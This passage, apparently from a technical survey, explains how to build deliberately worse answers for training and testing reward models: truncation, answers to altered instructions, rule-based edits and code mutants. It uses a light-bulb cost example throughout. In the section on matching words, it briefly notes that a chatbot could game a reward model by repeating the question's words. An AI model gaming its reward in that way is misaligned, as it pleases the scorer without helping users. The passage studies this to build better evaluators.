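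Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete notes. Someone building worse answers has an easier job than these judges, because they know what each edit was meant to remove. Checking whether an answer suggests a way to spend less, for example, works much better than checking whether the answer is worse.

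### Cutting off the end

Truncation is the simplest of these edits, but its effect depends heavily on where the program cuts.

An answer cut at the end of a sentence still ends cleanly, so a reward model has to detect what is missing. Cutting the bulb answer after its second sentence removes only the LED tip. If it is cut after the first, the user gets the bulb's daily energy use but no cost.

Cutting an answer off mid-sentence, for example at "9 kWh", can leave a calculation that is correct so far but doesn't answer the question. It also leaves no full stop. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) used that clue to audit about 1,400 chatbot responses and found 110 without final punctuation. The clue is useful for an audit, but a reward model could learn to check the last character and then penalise complete answers that end in a table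 or a line of code.

*At a token limit.* Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually cap the number a model may write. Applying a fixed cap to finished answers shortens only the long ones. The builder has to discard the short ones because both answers in the pair would be identical. A cap also affects some languages more than others. In the same audit, 69% of the responses without final punctuation came from conditions where the models wrote in Norwegian, which takes more tokens per word than English. The limit can also fall inside a number, turning "$1.80" into "$1".

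Of the three, the token limit is closest to what happens in practice. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning hit a cap of 4,352 tokens in 1.3–10.3% of their test answers, and in 20–55% of their answers to problems unlike those in training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) notes that a cut-off mathematics solution can lose crucial information and necessary logical steps.

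The damage also depends on where the original answer puts its conclusion. If the bulb answer had begun with "It costs $1.80", cutting it in half would have removed only the explanation. Always removing the last 50% therefore ruins answers that end with their conclusion but barely hurts those that begin with it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested whether automatic metrics give truncated text lower scores. They cut progressively more off the end of human-written summaries, translations and encyclopedia paragraphs, and checked whether the score kept falling. Versions of several popular metrics, including BERTScore, BARTScore, ROUGE and COMET, failed this test on at least one dataset.

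BERTScore, which compares a text with a human-written reference, may not fall when the text's ending is deleted. It combines precision, which measures how well the text's content matches the reference, with recall, which measures how much of the reference the text covers. Cutting the end off a news summary lowered recall but raised precision, probably because different summaries of the same article are most alike at the start, and the two effects cancelled out. The researchers recommend giving recall more weight. A score that mostly measures the quality of the remaining text is unlikely to fall much when part of the text is deleted.

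He and colleagues also replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones at different points in the text. MAUVE, a metric that compares collections of texts, fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. This version of MAUVE used only the language model GPT-2's internal representation of the final token, which mostly reflected nearby text. With RoBERTa instead, the score fell by about 90% or more in all three positions. Many reward models also take their score from the final token, so it makes sense to test deletions separately at different positions in the answer. However, GPT-2 is old, and current models keep track of much longer texts.

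Ordinary preference data may not teach reward models much about how answers should end. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the ends off both answers in every training pair and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs. A small model scored 75.85% when trained on full answers, 76.35% when trained on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. On a second dataset, keeping only the first half raised the score from 65.96% to 72.16%.

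Both answers lost their endings, so these models were never trained on a comparison in which a complete answer beat an incomplete one. They did just as well, which suggests that the better answer can usually be recognized from its early part, and that RewardBench rarely depends on how an answer ends. Pairing a full answer with its own truncated copy provides that comparison, because the two differ only in the missing ending.

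### What removal cannot produce

Deleting text rarely creates a confident falsehood, because if every sentence in the good answer was true, the sentences that remain are normally true as well. For example, no deletion from the bulb answer will make it recommend a 45-watt LED. The exceptions occur when the deletion removes a qualification. "Take one tablet a day unless you are pregnant" becomes dangerous without its last four words.

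Deletion also doesn't produce a wrong method. Without the 9 kWh, the solution has a gap, but it still multiplies where it should. If all the worse answers in the training data are made by deletion, the reward model has no examples of a solution that divides 9 kWh by $0.20 and presents $45 in complete, orderly steps.

The shortened answer also stays on the subject. It may fail to reach the monthly cost, but it won't calculate the yearly cost instead.

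## Answering a changed version of the instruction

Sometimes a chatbot misreads a question and writes an excellent answer to a different one. Builders can produce this flaw on purpose by altering the instruction, getting a good answer to the altered version, and using that answer as the rejected one for the original.

Suppose a builder changes the bulb question so that the bulb draws 40 watts instead of 60. A good answer to the new question would be:

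> The bulb uses 0.04 kW × 5 hours = 0.2 kWh a day. Over 30 days that comes to 6 kWh, which costs $1.20 at $0.20 per kWh. Replacing it with an LED of about 6 watts would cut the cost by 85%.

Every step is correct for a 40-watt bulb, but the user asked about a 60-watt bulb, so the cost is a third too low. The two answers otherwise have the same sentences, layout and tone, and almost the same length.

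The main advantage is that the language model answers an instruction as it normally would. It isn't asked for errors, so it has no reason to refuse, hedge, or add a note that a figure is wrong. The rejected answer should be as fluent and confident as the chosen one, and it has no gaps to repair.

Asking a model directly for errors is less reliable than changing the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, told GPT-4 to write answers that looked right but were unhelpful. Most were either correct or obviously bad. For example, when asked why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, also struggled to get wrong answers of the right difficulty when they asked GPT-4 for a particular stylistic lure, and they switched to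 changing the instruction for part of their data.

### Building a pair with one prompt

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta developed the best-known version of the technique in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) to train a judge without any human labels. The judge is a language model that reads an instruction and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and names the better answer.

They started with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and selected 20,582 instructions that a language model had classified as reasoning tasks. For each one, they built a pair as follows:

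1. A language model, Mixtral, answers the instruction normally. This baseline answer becomes the chosen one.
2. A single prompt then shows Mixtral the instruction and the baseline answer. It asks for a modified instruction that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original.
3. In the same reply, Mixtral writes a high-quality answer to the modified instruction. The prompt specifies that this answer should not suit the original.
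4. The new answer becomes the rejected one. The training example contains the original instruction and both answers, in random order so that the judge can't learn to favour a position.

The training example includes the 60-watt question and two tidy calculations but not the modified instruction, so the judge has to work out that one of the calculations is about another bulb.

Because the same model writes both answers, the pair doesn't reflect the differences between a strong chatbot and a weak one. Mixtral also sees the baseline answer before it writes the new one. This probably helps it use a similar format, although the prompt includes no instruction to match length or layout.

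Step 2 is the weak point because Mixtral has to change the instruction enough to make the second answer wrong, but not so much that the two answers are no longer comparable. Wang and colleagues later discard pairs that their judge never labels as intended, but only the wording of the prompt controls the change itself. Even so, judges trained on these pairs scored 83.8 on RewardBench, compared with 80.7 for judges trained on bad answers that were requested directly.

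### How far to move the instruction

A builder can change one number, change what the user wants to know, or borrow an answer to something unrelated. For the bulb question, the range looks like this:

| Change | New instruction | Good answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| A number | The bulb draws 40 watts | The $1.20 answer above |
| A constraint | The user wants the cost over a year | The same working, but "over a year" it comes to 109.5 kWh, which costs $21.90 |
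| The question | How do I work out what a bulb costs to run? | "Multiply the bulb's power in kilowatts by the hours it runs and the price per kWh. An LED is cheaper." |
| The topic | How do I keep basil alive indoors? | "Put it on a sunny windowsill and water it when the soil feels dry." |

The label is more likely to be correct further down the table. Nobody would accept advice about basil as an answer to the bulb question, but such an obvious mismatch also makes the pair nearly useless for training once the reward model can recognise the topic.

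#### Neighbouring questions

Zeng and colleagues worked near the middle of this range. They built LLMBar, a set of 419 test pairs for automatic evaluators. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Two of its subsets use changed instructions.

For the *Neighbor* subset, with 134 pairs, they looked for the new instruction in the dataset that the original came from. They first turned each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar two embeddings were. Then they picked

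I′ = the instruction with the highest sim(I, I′) among those with sim(I, I′) < ε

where I is the original instruction, I′ the new one and ε a cap that keeps out near-duplicates. Without the cap, the search would return a rewording of the original whenever the dataset contained one.

One original instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The search found a question about how to calculate a cube's surface area in general, and its answer gives the formula 6s². The right answer in the pair is just "96". (A small language model had first answered 144, so Zeng and colleagues corrected it by hand. A changed-instruction pair still needs a good answer to the original.)

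For the 92 pairs in the *GPTInst* subset, GPT-4 wrote the new instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 had to write an instruction closely related to the original. A correct answer to the new instruction had to look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original, but be wrong for the original. Zeng and colleagues also tried having ChatGPT write the new instructions, but it failed in almost all cases.

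GPT-4 usually changed an instruction by swapping a phrase for a related one, so a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" became a question about "bigger fish to fry". The retrieved instructions were more varied.

Zeng and colleagues also gave the wrong answers a more appealing style. In *Neighbor*, a small model wrote the right answers, and stronger models or people wrote the wrong ones. Zeng and colleagues then collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from ChatGPT-based evaluators, dropped the pair if most verdicts were correct, and checked the remaining pairs by hand.

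The table gives the percentage of pairs that different evaluators got right, where guessing gets 50%:

| Evaluator | Neighbor | GPTInst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 64.2 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4, most elaborate prompt | 85.4 | 89.7 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 17.9 | 29.3 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 38.1 | 30.4 |
| Reward model trained on language-model labels | 17.9 | 20.7 |

ChatGPT's scores are low partly by design, because the filter removed pairs that were easy for ChatGPT. The filter didn't use the two reward models, but they still did much worse than guessing. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, they got 68% and 70%. They seem to have scored the better-looking answer higher whether or not it addressed the instruction.

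Adding a few rules to the prompt, including one to consider first whether an answer carries out the instruction, raised GPT-4's accuracy on *Neighbor* from 64.2% to 78.7%. This suggests that GPT-4 could often recognise the mismatch between answer and instruction but gave it too little weight.

These results are from 2023, and newer models do better. Park and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 79.1% on *Neighbor* and 86.4% on *GPTInst*. The construction is still in use. In the Focus subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a language model slightly rewrites real users' prompts, and each item compares one normal answer with three answers to rewritten prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses *RewardBench 2* to compare evaluation methods.

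*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs instructions from the same dataset whose embeddings have a similarity between 0.75 and 0.9 (the maximum is 1). In one pair, one instruction asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Averaged over four datasets, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter model picked the answer that belonged to the instruction 53.6% of the time, when ignoring the instruction would give about 50%. People picked the right answer 82.8% of the time.

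#### Unrelated questions

At the far end of the range, a builder doesn't need to write anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, reused the answers in an existing set of 700,000 preference pairs. They shuffled the dataset twice and lined up the copies, so that every instruction came with its own two answers and four answers to other people's questions. Three rules set the labels:

- If both answers belong to the instruction, the original label stands.
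- If only one belongs, it wins, even if it was the rejected answer in the original pair.
- If neither belongs, the result is a tie.

Each instruction has six answers, which make 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair, eight combine an answer that belongs to the instruction with a borrowed one, and six are ties between two borrowed answers.

That would add almost 10 million pairs, and Liu and colleagues expected most to be too easy. They therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the original data and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. (Their reward model reads both answers together and estimates the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each separately.) They kept a pair only if

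|estimated probability − correct probability| ≥ 0.2

where the correct probability is 1 or 0 for a win or a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the originals, so roughly a third of the new pairs they checked must have survived.

That is a surprisingly high share for answers to random questions, and tie pairs may explain much of it. A pair with the bulb answer and the basil advice survives only if the reward model gives the right answer less than an 80% chance of winning, but a tie pair survives if the reward model gives either answer at least a 70% chance, which could happen just because one is longer.

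The tie pairs also show that Liu and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, aimed to stop the reward model from rewarding features unrelated to the instruction. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) accordingly groups *RRM* with methods that weaken the influence of spurious features. It groups CROME, which rewrites one quality at a time, with methods that strengthen the influence of relevant features.

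### Changes that leave the answer right

A changed instruction doesn't always produce a worse answer. Suppose the builder's model replaces "over 30 days" with "over a month of 30 days". The cost is still $1.80, so the answer is as good as the original, and labeling it worse would be an error.

One of LLMBar's examples of GPT-4's rewrites is almost as close to the original. The original asks why we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as immoral, and the rewrite asks why we feel guilt when we believe our behaviour is unethical. A good answer to one would also answer the other fairly well. Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by hand before adding it to the test set, but that is impractical for hundreds of thousands of training pairs.

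Park and colleagues automated part of the check. After GPT-4 wrote a new instruction, they asked it whether the two instructions were "asking the same thing" and kept the new one only if it answered no. This should catch the month of 30 days, but it can miss changes that add something. If the new bulb question asks for two ways to spend less instead of one, the instructions are clearly different, but the answer will still give the correct cost, the working and two suggestions, which would satisfy most users who had asked for one. It would be better to ask whether a good answer to the new instruction would fail the old one.

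Similarity scores have the same weakness. The 40-watt question and the month-of-30-days question each differ from the original by only a few characters, so an embedding would probably place both very close to it. A similarity cap strict enough to exclude the harmless rewording would also exclude the change from 60 watts to 40, which makes the best pair in the table. For small changes in a calculation, working out both results and keeping the pair only if the results differ is safer.

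Wang and colleagues print a training example in which the two answers barely differ. The instruction asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same formula and steps to get 35%. The judge found no errors in either, but preferred the one that said "percentage difference" over the one that said "percentage increase" and "percentage calculation". Since the formula measures growth from 12,000, "increase" is arguably the more exact word. A judge can learn very little about reasoning from this pair, and may learn the wrong preference.

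Borrowed answers have this problem too, though less often. A reply like "Could you give me more details?" suits many instructions, and a large dataset may contain the same question twice.

### What these pairs teach

A reward model can't rank these pairs reliably without considering the instruction. This matters because reward models often rely on the instruction too little, as the experiments that removed the questions in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* suggested.

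The builder can make this stricter by using each pair in both directions. For the 60-watt question, the $1.80 answer is chosen and the $1.20 answer rejected. For the 40-watt question, the labels are reversed. Now imagine a reward model that ignores the instruction and scores the $1.80 answer higher by d, perhaps because it likes the phrasing. Its total loss on the two pairs is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

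The total loss is lowest when d is 0, where it is 1.39, and rises to about 2.3 when d is 2. A preference that depends only on the answers therefore raises the total, and the reward model can get below 1.39 only by scoring the answers differently under the two instructions.

The pairs in *RRM* have a similar effect across the whole dataset, because an answer chosen for its own instruction is also used as the rejected answer for a different one. Chosen answers were longer in around 60% of the original pairs, but lengths were much more balanced in the expanded data.

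### What they miss

Changed-instruction pairs teach a reward model only to check whether an answer fits the instruction. Both answers in a typical pair are true and well reasoned, so those features cancel out in the update formula, just as matching style does. A reward model trained only on such pairs would not learn to mark down the answer that recommends a 45-watt LED, because that answer is about the right bulb, period and price.

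Park and colleagues' results fit this. When they left the changed-instruction pairs out of a judge's training data, its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on two broader tests fell by less than half a point. Part of the drop on LLMBar is probably because they had adapted the method behind *GPTInst*, as they point out.

The exception is a changed detail that also changes the correct answer. "They're red, green, and blue" is true as an answer to the question about additive colours but false as an answer to the one about subtractive colours. To rank that pair, a reward model must have learned something about colour.

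The bulb answer is a partial exception. It gives the wrong cost for a 60-watt bulb, but a reward model can detect the error from the first line, where 0.04 kW doesn't match 60 watts. The multiplications that follow are correct, so the pair trains the model to check the starting figure but not the arithmetic. If both answers gave only the final cost, the model would have to do the calculation to tell them apart, but neither would be a good answer because the question requires the working.

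### Matching words instead of reading

The reward model may not even learn to read the instruction, because it may be able to pick the better answer by matching words. The good bulb answer repeats seven terms from the question: "bulb", "5 hours", "day", "30 days", "cost", "$0.20" and "kWh". The answer about a whole year repeats all but "30 days". The general method repeats two ("bulb" and "kWh"), and the basil advice repeats none.

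So a program that picks the answer with more shared terms would rank three of the four pairs correctly without using any knowledge of electricity. It would fail only on the 40-watt answer, which repeats all seven terms. But chatbots often begin by restating the question, and if these answers began with "A 60-watt bulb uses" and "A 40-watt bulb uses", the count would separate that pair too.

Using each pair in both directions doesn't stop a reward model from learning to count shared words. It cancels preferences that depend on the answer alone, but word overlap also depends on the instruction. The one-year answer shares fewer words with the 30-day question than the 30-day answer does, and more with the one-year question, so counting shared words picks the right answer both times. A chatbot trained against a reward model that does this could raise its score by repeating the question.

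The percentage example from Wang and colleagues may encourage the habit of favoring answers that repeat the instruction's words. The instruction contains the word "difference", and the preferred answer repeats it in the phrase the judge cited as its reason. Wang and colleagues don't report how often counting shared words would have picked the intended answer across their pairs.

A builder can easily check the finished dataset for this shortcut by counting the words each answer shares with the instruction. If the answer with more shared words is the chosen one much more than half the time, the reward model can learn to favor word overlap. One remedy is to add pairs like LLMBar's cube question, where the right answer, "96", shares no words with the instruction, while the wrong one repeats "surface area", "cube", "length" and "side".

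## Editing answers by fixed rules

Changing the bulb in the question from 60 watts to 40 produced a good rejected answer, but a language model had to write it. A program can edit an answer directly by finding something of a known type, such as a number, a name or a comparison sign in code, and replacing it according to a fixed rule.

Such edits cost almost nothing, and anyone who reruns the program with the same random seed gets the same edits. The program can also log which characters it changed, so the builder can count the errors of each kind or train a model to point to the faulty words. Refusals aren't a problem either, because a program that swaps numbers will change a drug dose like any other number.

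### Swapping, negating and shuffling

Many of the rules for prose come from research on summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rules to train FactCC, a model that checks whether a sentence in a summary agrees with the article. They took sentences from news articles and made them false. To swap a name or number, their program worked as follows:

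1. Tag every name, date and quantity in the sentence and in the article.
2. Sort these into two groups, one for names and one for numbers and dates.
3. Pick one item from the sentence at random.
4. Replace it with a different item from the same group in the article.

These two groups are too broad. People, places and institutions all count as names, so a place can replace a person, as in the printed example that begins "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". In the bulb answer, the same rule could replace "30 days" with "$0.20". *GO FIGURE* (2020) sorts names more finely, so an organisation replaces an organisation. It also separates replacements taken from the same article and those taken from anywhere in the collection. The second kind should be easier to catch, because the new name may not appear in the article.

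A chatbot's answer often has no source article, so the builder has to supply the replacements, such as a list of cities or a range of plausible wattages. Units need only a short list, but most unit swaps are crude. For example, changing "9 watts" to "9 kilowatts" makes an LED bulb a thousand times more powerful.

FactCC's negation rule picks a random auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "would", and adds "not" or "n't". If the sentence is already negative, it removes the negation. The bulb answer has only one auxiliary verb, so the only possible result is that an LED "would not cut the cost by 85%". That is false, but it could mean that the saving is smaller, larger or zero. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which negates questions by rule, leaves out questions where the scope of the negation is unclear or the rules can't handle the sentence structure, then checks the grammar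 and meaning of the rest.

Other rules damage the order or flow of a text. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) picked a random stretch of a summary, averaging about five words, and repeated, deleted or shuffled it. Shuffling has the advantage of keeping every word, so the length stays the same. But a current chatbot would hardly ever write "cost the cut would by 85%", so a reward model would learn little from rejecting it. Shuffling whole sentences is subtler: if the bulb answer opened with "Over 30 days that comes to 9 kWh", each sentence would still be grammatical, but the explanation would be out of order.

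### Breaking a countable limit

If the instruction sets a limit that a program can check by counting, the program can edit the answer until the answer breaks that limit. The bulb answer has 41 words, not counting the two mathematical symbols. If the user had asked for at most 45 words, adding "Here is the calculation first:" would make it 46 words long.

The label then correctly reflects the limit, but the longer answer always loses, and a reward model could learn to penalise length in general. The builder can prevent this by also using the pair with the opposite limit. If the user asks for at least 45 words, the 46-word version wins. Limits unrelated to length also avoid the problem. For example, if the user wants prices with two decimal places, "$1.800" breaks the limit with a single extra character.

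A small violation may not matter much, though. Most users would mind one extra word less than a wrong cost, but an ordinary preference pair gives both failures the same label.

### Local and propagated edits

Suppose the program makes a local edit to the bulb answer, changing only "5 hours" to "6 hours". The first line becomes "0.06 kW × 6 hours = 0.3 kWh a day", which is false because the product is 0.36. The user still gets the right cost and may take the 6 for a typo.

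A propagated edit changes a value and recomputes everything that depends on it:

> The bulb uses 0.06 kW × 6 hours = 0.36 kWh a day. Over 30 days that comes to 10.8 kWh, which costs $2.16 at $0.20 per kWh. Replacing it with an LED of about 9 watts would cut the cost by 85%.

The lines now agree with each other, but the cost is 20% too high. This would be a good answer about a bulb that runs 6 hours a day, so the program has in effect produced a changed-instruction answer without a language model. To put the error in the reasoning, the program has to change a result instead of an input, for example by writing 0.06 × 5 = 0.5 and carrying the 0.5 forward.

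| Edit | Daily use | 30-day use | Cost | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: 5 hours becomes 6 | 0.06 × 6 = 0.3 | 9 kWh | $1.80 | Check the first multiplication |
| Propagated from the hours | 0.06 × 6 = 0.36 | 10.8 kWh | $2.16 | Compare the hours with the question |
| Propagated from the first result | 0.06 × 5 = 0.5 | 15 kWh | $3.00 | Check the first multiplication |

The propagated edits do more harm, because the user gets a wrong cost. They also change several numbers instead of one, which probably puts the two answers further apart in the reward model's internal representation. This produces a larger update only while the model still ranks the pair wrongly or with little confidence. The local edit is easier to make, because to propagate a change, the program has to identify which numbers depend on which. That is simple if the builder generated the problem from a formula.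 In a free-form answer, the program must first find the equations, and if it misses one, the answer contradicts itself.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* propagates errors through logical proofs. The method starts from a proof that a program has verified and corrupts one step, using a type of error that suits the inference rule at that step. A symbolic prover, a program that applies logical rules exactly, then rederives all the later steps from the false one. The earlier steps stay the same. A final check confirms that the altered step is the first invalid one.

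*DiARC* (2026) makes rejected answers to grid puzzles in two ways. The solver sees examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Some rejected answers are local edits that visually alter the correct grid. Others come from inverting or editing the rule, so the mistake can affect the whole grid consistently. The preference pairs train the puzzle solver directly, without a separate reward model.

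### Early evaluators trained and tested on rules

FactCC was an early sign that a model could learn something useful from errors generated by rules. Kryściński and colleagues chose their rules after reading the output of summarisation systems, where wrong names, numbers and pronouns were the most common factual errors. *CLIFF* (2021) later found names in over 55% of the errors that misused information from the source.

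The rules produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them false. Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarisation systems, which they had labelled by hand. Its average accuracy across the true and false groups, weighted equally, was 74.15%. The same base model scored about 52% after training on either of two existing datasets for related tasks, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison favours FactCC somewhat, because its training sentences came from the same kind of news articles as the test sentences.

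The training data was also designed so that clumsy wording would not reveal whether a sentence was false. The researchers produced some of the true sentences by translating a sentence into another language and back, and the program applied its damaging edits to both the originals and these paraphrases. The program also repeated or dropped random words in true and false examples.

Sai, Dixit and colleagues used rules to test evaluators instead of training them. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), they wrote 34 templates covering 18 qualities and six tasks, including translation, summaries and dialogue. Most of the templates damage one quality. For example, one turns "Beethoven was a German musician" into "Beethoven was a German architect". Others make harmless changes, such as writing "two" for "2". (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*,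 test reward models with harmless rules of this kind.)

Fifteen annotators rated how much damage each template did, on a scale from 0 to 10. After rescaling all the scores to run from 0 to 1, Sai and colleagues calculated

deviation = (change in human score) − (change in metric score)

If people take off 0.7 for an inserted "not" and an automatic metric takes off 0.1, the metric's deviation is −0.6. None of the 25 metrics tested detected every kind of damage. Even the stronger ones, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, barely reacted to negations, antonyms and changed names or numbers in translations. These metrics are old, but the set-up is still useful because it compares the size of the drop with human judgement. However, the annotators rated templates rather than individual edits, so their ratings can't be used to find the cases where a usually harmful rule did no harm.

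Zhong and colleagues went back to training, this time with a separate rule for each quality. Their evaluator, UniEval, answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a summary is coherent, and its score is the probability of "yes". For each quality they made 30,000 examples, half good and half damaged. The table gives the correlation with human ratings of summaries, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking, for UniEval and for BARTScore, the best earlier general evaluator they tested:

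| Quality | How the rule damages a summary | UniEval | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Replaces one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary | 0.575 | 0.448 |
| Consistency | Swaps names, numbers or antonyms, or cuts part of a sentence | 0.446 | 0.382 |
| Fluency | Repeats, deletes or shuffles a few words | 0.449 | 0.356 |
| Relevance | Replaces several sentences | 0.426 | 0.356 |

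Part of UniEval's advantage over BARTScore came from an earlier training stage on about 185,000 examples from related tasks, rather than from the rule-based edits. Without that stage, UniEval's average fell from 0.474 to 0.422, compared with 0.385 for BARTScore.

Zhong and colleagues also trained evaluators on one rule at a time. The evaluator trained only on inconsistent summaries scored 0.472 on consistency but 0.176 on coherence. A reward model trained on answers with swapped numbers may likewise be poor at detecting bad organisation, so anyone relying on rules probably needs a separate rule for each kind of flaw.

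### Mutating code and running the tests

Since 2025, much of the work with rule-made errors has been on code, where a program can both introduce errors and check for them. The technique comes from mutation testing, which software engineers use to check whether their tests catch bugs. The builder makes one small change to a program that passes its tests, and keeps the resulting "mutant" if at least one test now fails.

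*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 kinds of change, such as replacing + with −, "and" with "or", or 5 with 6, and deleting a statement. The generator edits the program's syntax tree, a representation of its structure, so the changed program is still valid code. For example, a function for the bulb question might return `watts / 1000 * hours * days * price`. Replacing the second `*` with `+` changes its result from $1.80 to $6.30, so any test with the question's numbers will fail. The builder changes only one character, and running the program carries the error through to the result.

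This check also filters out harmless changes. Suppose the function begins by returning 0 if `watts <= 0`, and the rule changes this to `watts < 0`. A 0-watt bulb now goes through the full calculation, which also gives 0. No test can fail because of the change, so the builder discards the mutant.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) applied this method to 974 short Python problems, producing 7,358 bugs for 726 of them and none for the other 248. It then used the bugs to train a model to find inputs that make a program give a wrong result. Half of the training examples were correct programs, so that the model would not learn to call every program buggy.

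A failed test is good evidence that a mutant is worse, but a pass doesn't mean it is as good as the original. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) had a model write tests aimed at specific mutants. After four rounds, the tests caught only 57.7% of the mutants from one rule on a set of Java problems. Some of the mutants that passed had changes in code that the tests never reached. Discarding every mutant that passes therefore loses some real bugs, but this is better than keeping false labels.

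Builders can filter further to avoid errors that are too obvious. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about describing what code should do, removes mutants that crash in normal use. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) requires a mutant to run without errors and give a different output from the original. When several qualify, it picks the one whose executed lines most closely match the original's.

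Few of these projects train a reward model on pairs. *MIST-RL* (2026), for instance, uses mutants to train a model to write tests, and rewards each test only for catching mutants that earlier tests missed. But a correct program and its mutant would make a clean preference pair, because they differ only in the bug. Ribeiro and colleagues built such pairs because a model's failed attempt usually differs from the reference solution in variable names and structure too. However, what they learned from the pairs did not help to rank programs written by models.

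Rules also limit the variety of bugs. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), which rewards coding agents for tests that catch mutants, compared fixed rules with an adversary that rewrites the repaired code to change its behaviour. Every version with the adversary beat fixed rules on all three measures, the strongest by 2.6 to 6.7 points. *POSTCONDBENCH* combines the two approaches. A program picks a line, such as a loop condition, and a language model writes a faulty replacement. The builder still knows exactly where the error is, and the tests still confirm it.

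### Where rules break down

Fixed rules reliably make an answer worse when a program can check the damage, such as by redoing a sum, running a test or counting words. Changing named facts is almost as reliable if the builder has a trusted list of them. For example, changing the capital of France from Paris to Lyon makes a sentence false regardless of the rest of the answer.

Without such a check, a swap can be harmless. In an example from *CLIFF*, an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found in Bettisfield, a name taken from the source article. Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire, so the supposedly false sentence may be true and more precise. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a similar fault in their fluency rule, which deletes words from a summary and labels the result as worse even when the words were unimportant and the sentence still reads well.

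Fixed rules also introduce grammatical errors. If a program replaces "LED" with "halogen bulb", "an LED" becomes "an halogen bulb", and a reward model can reject the answer from the grammar alone. A second rule could correct the article, but each new kind of swap is likely to need its own repairs.

Some flaws are very hard to write as rules. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved lapses of common sense in the summaries, which people spot easily but no simple transformation produces. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, also describes rule-made data as a bottleneck because rules can't simulate every type of error.

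Judgement, relevance and depth are even harder to degrade by rule. A program can replace the LED tip with a sentence from another answer, much as UniEval's relevance rule does, but it can't choose a tip that is true and on topic but not worth the trouble. Zhong and colleagues needed dull replies to train a dialogue evaluator but had no rule for making a reply dull, so they gave a small chatbot only one sentence to respond to and used what it wrote.

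## Whether the degraded answer is really worse

When a program deletes a sentence from the bulb answer, the builder knows exactly what changed, but not necessarily whether the answer got worse. Nobody reads every pair in a large training set to check, so the label only reflects which answer the builder intended to be worse.

Sometimes knowing how an answer was degraded is enough to show that it is worse. If a program changes 60 watts to 40 and recomputes everything that follows, the resulting cost is wrong, and having a language model check the pair can only introduce mistakes. Checking also costs money and throws out some good pairs along with the bad ones.

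But all five techniques can produce label errors. In prompted corruption, the language model may make changes that leave the answer correct, like the two errors that cancelled out to give $1.80. Deletion may remove something the reader didn't need, such as a price the user had supplied. Truncation does no harm if everything the user asked for comes before the cut. A changed-instruction answer may also satisfy the original instruction, for example by giving two ways to save when the user wanted one. A rule-based edit may replace a name or number with one that is just as correct.

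A label is wrong if the rejected answer is better than the chosen one, or just as good. When the two are equally good, the standard loss still pushes their scores apart, and the reward model can do this only by rewarding a difference in style.

### When most of the rejected answers are right

Some of the most detailed figures on this problem come from answer pairs in which nobody degraded an answer on purpose. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to make a chatbot more accurately recall documents they had already trained it on. For each question, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was whatever the chatbot wrote. They trained the chatbot on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

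As with degraded answers, the label depends entirely on how the pair was made. This case is extreme because a chatbot that has learned the material will often answer correctly.

To find out how often, they had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini score each rejected answer from 0 to 1, and counted it as factually wrong if it scored below 0.5. They did this in two ways:

- For questions about a single fact, such as which team a footballer played for in 1970, the judge saw the question and both answers. It had to ignore length, format and level of detail.
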